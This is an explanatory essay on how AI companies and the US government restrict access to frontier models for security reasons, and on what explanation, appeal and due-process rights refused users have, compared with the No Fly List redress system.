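A partial refusal can still harm the people who most need the missing capability. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 5% of requests to write code demonstrating a software flaw under ordinary safeguards, and 90% with Daybreak Blue access. If the identity check wrongly rejects a defender, he loses almost all of the model's help with that task, though he can still use it to write reports.

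Companies might eventually be able to build such restrictions into the model itself. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a training method called GRAM, which keeps risky subjects in separate parts of a model so that its developer can offer different users different capabilities. Training a separate model for every combination would be far too expensive for the largest models. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on general text and code while isolating virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A virologist could then get the virology part without the cybersecurity part. The largest model they tested had 5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, so it is not yet known whether the method works on much larger ones.

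## What explanation and appeal would a refused AI user have?

Suppose a freelance security tester applies for Daybreak Blue, the tier of OpenAI's security program open to individuals, and is turned down. OpenAI says its support staff cannot override the decision or "provide details about the checks behind the result". She can try again if the verification process offers another attempt, but she has no one to appeal to if she thinks the first result was wrong.

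OpenAI does explain some decisions. If it withdraws Daybreak access because a user's subscription or security settings no longer qualify, it sends a notice that identifies the problem. This carries little risk, because a user who responds by registering a security key has done what OpenAI wanted.

### What the companies offer now

Anthropic emails applicants to its Cyber Verification Program with a decision or a request for more information. In October 2026 Anthropic published five factors that can lead it to refuse an organisation:

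- The organisation's main business isn't defensive.
- Anthropic can't confirm who it is or what it does.
- Someone might divert the technology, or a government might compel access to it.
- It mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.
- It doesn't meet the stricter requirements of the tier it applied for.

Anthropic doesn't promise to tell an applicant which factor applied. A firm that works mostly for the police can probably guess, but one with an out-of-date business registration may need several attempts to find the problem. Refused applicants can reapply after seven days, which Anthropic recommends if they have stronger evidence, but it describes no appeal.

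Someone who loses a whole account can appeal. Anthropic asks banned users to log in and fill in a form, which its own Safeguards team reviews. Anthropic sets no deadline and warns that replies are currently slower than usual. OpenAI also has an appeal form, lists general reasons for closing accounts, and promises to respond "as promptly as possible".

Some users say they learned little from appealing. In *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, a developer in Kazakhstan wrote that OpenAI closed their account in March 2026 without naming a violation, rejected their appeal within a day, and said it would consider no further appeals. In *Account Deactivated*, the user rvarella complained that OpenAI was rejecting appeals without explanation even though a fault had closed some accounts by mistake. A reply in the thread confirmed the fault and directed affected users to support. OpenAI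 may have had good reasons in either case, but users can't respond to an accusation without knowing what it is.

The table compares these procedures with DHS TRIP, the government's redress program for travellers, as it works for an American denied boarding because of the No Fly List.

| | DHS TRIP | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's security program | Anthropic account bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Confirms whether he is on the No Fly List | Result of the check | Decision by email | Message at login |
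| Reasons | The criterion and, where possible, an unclassified summary | None for a failed identity check | General factors published, but no promise to say which applied | General categories |
| Chance to respond | Written response with evidence | Another attempt, if offered | New application after seven days | Appeal form |
| Independent decision-maker | Partly: TSA decides after the Screening Center's recommendation | No | No, though the US government helps review the top tier | No |
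| Deadline | No overall deadline | None | Targets of two days and two weeks for the lower two tiers, and none for the top tier | None |
| Court review | Federal appeals court | No special route | No special route | No special route |

DHS TRIP gives better reasons and has a route to court, but it can be very slow. Of the nine Americans who had asked why they were on the No Fly List, eight were still waiting at the time of GAO's count. The tester might fix a blurred photograph and get into Anthropic's program within days. She can also try a rival company, while a listed traveller can't avoid the ban by choosing another airline. Trying a rival wouldn't help if the companies shared a list of refused users, and it already helps less if the problem is her ID, because Persona checks documents for both companies.

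### When a company acts alone

The Constitution's due process guarantee binds only the government, so a private company acting alone can refuse the tester without a hearing. Her contract probably won't help either, because OpenAI never promised to admit her to Daybreak. A paying customer who loses an account has a better claim, perhaps to a refund, but that depends largely on how freely the terms let the company suspend accounts.

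US consumer law mainly forbids unfair and deceptive practices. If a company advertised a human review of every appeal but left the reviews to software, that could be deceptive. Companies have no general duty to explain a refusal, but federal law entitles rejected loan applicants to the specific reasons. A similar rule for AI companies would therefore have a precedent, although their explanations could help someone attack a power station, a risk lenders rarely face.

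If the tester lived in Berlin, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would give her more grounds to challenge the refusal. It restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, but it must let the person ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the result. A refusal that cost the tester most of her income might be serious enough to qualify, but refusing a hobbyist probably wouldn't be. If software alone had rejected her, a support team with no power to change the result would hardly meet the requirement for human intervention.

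The EU Court of Justice has interpreted these rights fairly broadly. In 2023 it held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be a restricted decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a verification company whose result OpenAI or Anthropic simply accepts. In 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how such a decision was reached. If the company says this would reveal a trade secret, a regulator or court weighs the secrecy claim against the person's right to an explanation. These rights belong to individuals, so they would not help a testing firm that wanted Anthropic's Red Team Access.

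Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires a hosting service to give a "clear and specific statement of reasons" for certain restrictions, including account suspensions. The duty applies only when the company objects to information the user provided as illegal or against its terms. That could cover a ban for uploading illegal images, but probably not a failed passport check, because the company isn't objecting to the passport as forbidden content.

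It is also unclear how much of a chatbot the act covers. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within it. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August 2026, but Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation covers its search function and that the status of ordinary chat is unsettled. The new duties start in January 2027 and include risk assessments, independent audits and data access for researchers. These could reveal problems that affect many users, but they don't give a banned user an appeal.

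### When the government is behind a company's refusal

US courts apply the Constitution to a private company's decision only if they treat it as the government's. They may do so if the government compelled the decision, if officials and the company made it together, or if the company was doing a job that traditionally only governments do. Checking customers' identities doesn't meet the last test, because banks and car rental firms routinely do it.

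If a law required AI companies to refuse everyone on a government list, a listed user could sue the government directly. Travellers already do this over the No Fly List, and nobody argues that the airline made the decision. If a company chose to consult a public list of suspected hackers, its refusals would normally count as private decisions, not government ones.

The difficult cases involve informal government pressure. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that officials may not coerce companies into punishing someone for their speech. But the same year it dismissed a case by social media users who said the government had pressed platforms to remove their posts, because they hadn't shown that future harm was likely to come from government pressure rather than the platforms' own policies. A refused AI user could easily run into the same problem.

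Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access, its top tier, "in collaboration with the US government". If an official vetoes an applicant, the applicant has a good argument that the government made the decision. That argument is much weaker if Anthropic listens to the official's doubts and then decides for itself. An applicant who receives only an email from Anthropic can't tell which happened. The same is true for anyone left out in June 2026, when another developer released its models to a small group of partners at the government's request, as Mayer Brown reported. Identifying the decision-maker in the notice would take almost no effort and would let an applicant know whom to challenge.

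### When the government gives the order itself

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June, which led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, was the government's own act. Normally, someone harmed by an agency's order can ask a court to set it aside under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), for instance because the agency ignored important evidence. But the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure*, a section of the 2018 Export Control Reform Act, exempts most export-control decisions from the APA's rules on public consultation and court review.

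Anthropic's finding that weaker models could detect the same software flaws might therefore have helped little in court, even if it made the order look unreasonable. The main remaining claims are that an order violates the Constitution or that Congress never gave the department the power to issue it. The Supreme Court stressed in 2025 that the second kind of claim rarely succeeds.

The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that, for people inside the United States, the rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, but a Fable user never sees the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department could reply that a user who asks enough questions can train a copy from the answers. But its own rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States object code, the machine-readable form of a program, as an export, even though engineers can sometimes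 reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of copying a model should be treated differently.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government, arguing that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, such as information needed to build equipment for cyberattacks. That could justify blocking those answers. But to justify blocking every foreigner's access to the whole model, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which was the point the two sides disputed. Judges are usually reluctant to overrule the government on technical questions about national security.

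A constitutional claim doesn't depend on the meaning of "export". In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in a separate dispute, after the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Lin found officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising the government. The next month a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude in a narrower case, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. A refused user would need similar evidence of punishment for speech to make a claim like the one Lin accepted, and most will have none.

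The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review* sets out Commerce's own appeal procedure. Anyone "directly and adversely affected" by many of the bureau's actions may appeal within 45 days, so an affected customer could arguably appeal too. The appellant submits a full written statement and may ask for an informal hearing, which the bureau can refuse. The Under Secretary who runs the bureau must decide within a "reasonable time" and give written reasons.

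Those written reasons are better than anything Daybreak offers. But the order stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary suspends it. He is hardly independent, since in an appeal of the June order he would have been reviewing a letter from his boss, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. If a case reaches court, the government may show classified evidence to the judge alone, as it does in No Fly cases.

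### Legion LegalTech v. United States

One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the US over the shutdown. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) describes Legion as a San Jose company whose software helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. Legion had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and its developers included Canadians working in Canada. Those Canadians would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality.

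Legion sued in Washington on 23 June 2026. It wanted a judge to cancel the order and planned to ask for an injunction to block it in the meantime. A court normally grants one only if waiting would cause harm that it can't repair later, and Legion called its harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It argued that it could never regain the ground it lost to competitors during a suspension because AI was advancing so fast.

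Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded three federal laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). One was the Administrative Procedure Act, so the exemption of export controls from that act would have been an obstacle. Legion could have replied that the exemption covers only decisions the export statute allows, and that the statute didn't allow this order.

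Legion also argued that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act protected Fable, because it stops the government from using its sanctions powers to block "informational materials" such as books and films. That argument looks weaker, because Commerce had relied on the export statute, which has no such limit.

The government lifted the order a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case in July. One of Legion's lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026)). Because Legion withdrew, no judge ruled on that question.

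Yonas Fikre kept suing after the government took him off the No Fly List, so the courts had to decide whether his case was moot, and they ultimately ruled that it was not. A plaintiff who withdraws, as Legion did, leaves the judge with nothing to decide but can usually sue again later.

If Legion had continued its lawsuit, it might have won on mootness too. Commerce had not publicly promised to refrain from issuing another such order, and courts can hear disputes that end too quickly to be litigated but are likely to happen again to the same plaintiff. The June order lasted only 18 days. The government could have replied that it lifted the order because Anthropic had fixed the problem with its filters, and that any future order would depend on different facts. But a small company that had its model back had little reason to pay lawyers to continue the case.

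### Would due process cover a list of barred AI users?

If the government created a secret list of people it reasonably suspected of planning cyberattacks and required every American AI company to refuse them, a court would probably judge the procedure by the *Mathews* test. That test weighs what a person stands to lose, the risk of mistakes and the government's interest. The June order is different because courts don't usually require individual hearings for a rule that covers a whole category of people. Foreigners living in the United States have due process rights, but most foreigners abroad could not rely on them.

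The court would first have to decide whether the listed person had lost liberty or property. Although nobody has a recognised right to use Claude, a ban covering every major model could keep a programmer from working, and courts have long treated a government ban on someone's chosen occupation as a loss of liberty. In 2017 the Supreme Court struck down a state law that kept registered sex offenders off social media, because it cut them off from a main way of speaking and learning. A listed person could argue that AI models now serve the same purposes. The list would also label him a suspected criminal while taking away something he could otherwise buy, which might satisfy the stigma-plus test if the government had made the accusation public enough.

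The government would answer that a refused user has plenty of alternatives. Judge Anna Brown protected international travel in the No Fly litigation partly because the plaintiffs could not realistically go by sea. A free model a few months behind the best ones is a much better substitute than a cargo ship is for a plane. The Fourth Circuit held that nobody has a right to convenient travel, and a court could say the same about the most convenient model. But the best free models need expensive computers, and a cloud company that rents them out might have to check the list too.

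The explanation and appeal a refused user would have probably depend on how much the list takes away. A ban from all the leading models looks much more like being on the No Fly List than like waiting in a long airport queue. Losing help with writing attack code looks closer to the queue, except for someone who earns a living from that work. The case for protection will also get stronger if more jobs depend on these models.

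The risk of mistakes would be high, as it was in aviation, because officials could act on a low standard of suspicion without hearing from the people they list. Suppose they list 100 people who asked a model for code to attack a power company's systems. Ten are attackers, and 90 are testers with permission. Officials tell each person which request worried them, and 80 of the testers produce contracts that the power company confirms. But two of the attackers learn enough from the explanation to persuade officials to remove them from the list.

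The list has shrunk from 100 people to 18, eight of them attackers. Explaining was worthwhile unless freeing one attacker does more than 40 times as much harm as wrongly barring one tester. Freeing someone who defaces small websites probably doesn't do that much harm, but freeing someone who could black out a city easily might, and in that case officials would need to confirm the contracts more carefully or withhold some of the details.

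The government's interest in secrecy may be stronger here than at an airport, because an attacker can respond to what he learns by opening another account within minutes, while a traveller can't easily act on it. But someone whose model has stopped answering already knows something is wrong. Secrecy would work better if companies quietly gave listed people a weaker model, but then an innocent person might never find out he had anything to appeal.

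If a court followed the No Fly rulings, it would probably require the government to confirm to refused users that they were listed, explain why as far as security allowed, and let them reply in writing, but not to hold a live hearing. In an emergency, the government could act first and take these steps soon afterwards.

### Safeguards and their costs

Giving reasons would correct many mistakes, but it could also teach attackers what to avoid. If OpenAI told a criminal that it had linked three of his accounts by their shared payment card, he would use a different card for the fourth. A company therefore has good reason to hide how it detects misuse, but little reason to hide from someone that his passport photograph was unreadable. When a request looks suspicious, the company could tell the user which request it was and ask who authorised the work without revealing its detection methods, since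 the user already knows what he asked.

Published criteria would help people before they apply and make it harder for officials to favour some applicants over others. CEPA, a think tank, quotes Anthropic's call for a government process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein called the June letter "standardless" and argued that Congress should set the standards if the government wants to switch models on and off. But criteria for AI go out of date quickly. A rule that covered only models able to find software flaws would miss one that was dangerous for another reason, so officials would need a way to act temporarily outside the criteria.

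Deadlines matter most to users who have already lost access. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, proposes that the government should have to prove its case with an independently validated finding and a written determination, and that orders should lapse if the government misses its deadlines. The agency would then bear the consequences of delay instead of the user. But a justified restriction could also end because of slow paperwork, and hurried reviewers may refuse anything complicated. Anthropic's two-week target for Red Team Access has already slipped because of high demand.

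Another weakness of the watchlist was that adding names took priority over reviewing old ones. Expiry dates would address this, because a listing could end after a year unless an official renewed it with current reasons. Reviewing 10,000 names a year at two hours each would take about ten full-time staff. Their work would be wasted if they renewed every listing automatically, and they would sometimes drop a person who later turned out to be dangerous.

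When the evidence is classified, a lawyer with a security clearance could challenge it for the listed person. This would be expensive and risk leaks, and the lawyer couldn't tell the client what the evidence says. The government has refused to cooperate with this approach in No Fly cases, so Congress or the courts would have to compel it. A company's secrets are usually commercial, and an outside reviewer bound by a confidentiality agreement could examine them at much lower cost.

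Appeals reveal only the mistakes that people complain about, so Anthropic's ban figures can't show its error rate. An outside auditor could check a random sample of 1,000 bans, including ones nobody appealed. If 5% were wrong, the auditor would find about 50, and the estimate would normally be within about one and a half percentage points of the true rate. At 20 minutes per ban, the review would take about 330 hours. The loss of privacy would be a bigger drawback than the time, because the auditor would have to read people's conversations.

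Limits on reusing identity data are the hardest safeguard for a company to offer by itself. TSA collected passengers' details to find terrorists and later helped immigration officers use them to find people to deport. Anthropic says it uses identity data only to confirm who users are and to meet its legal and safety obligations, and doesn't share the data beyond its verification partners except where the law requires it. The company can keep that promise and still have to obey a government demand for the records. Deleting passport images soon after each check would leave fewer records to hand over, but would also make it harder to review a disputed refusal or recognise a banned user who comes back under another name.
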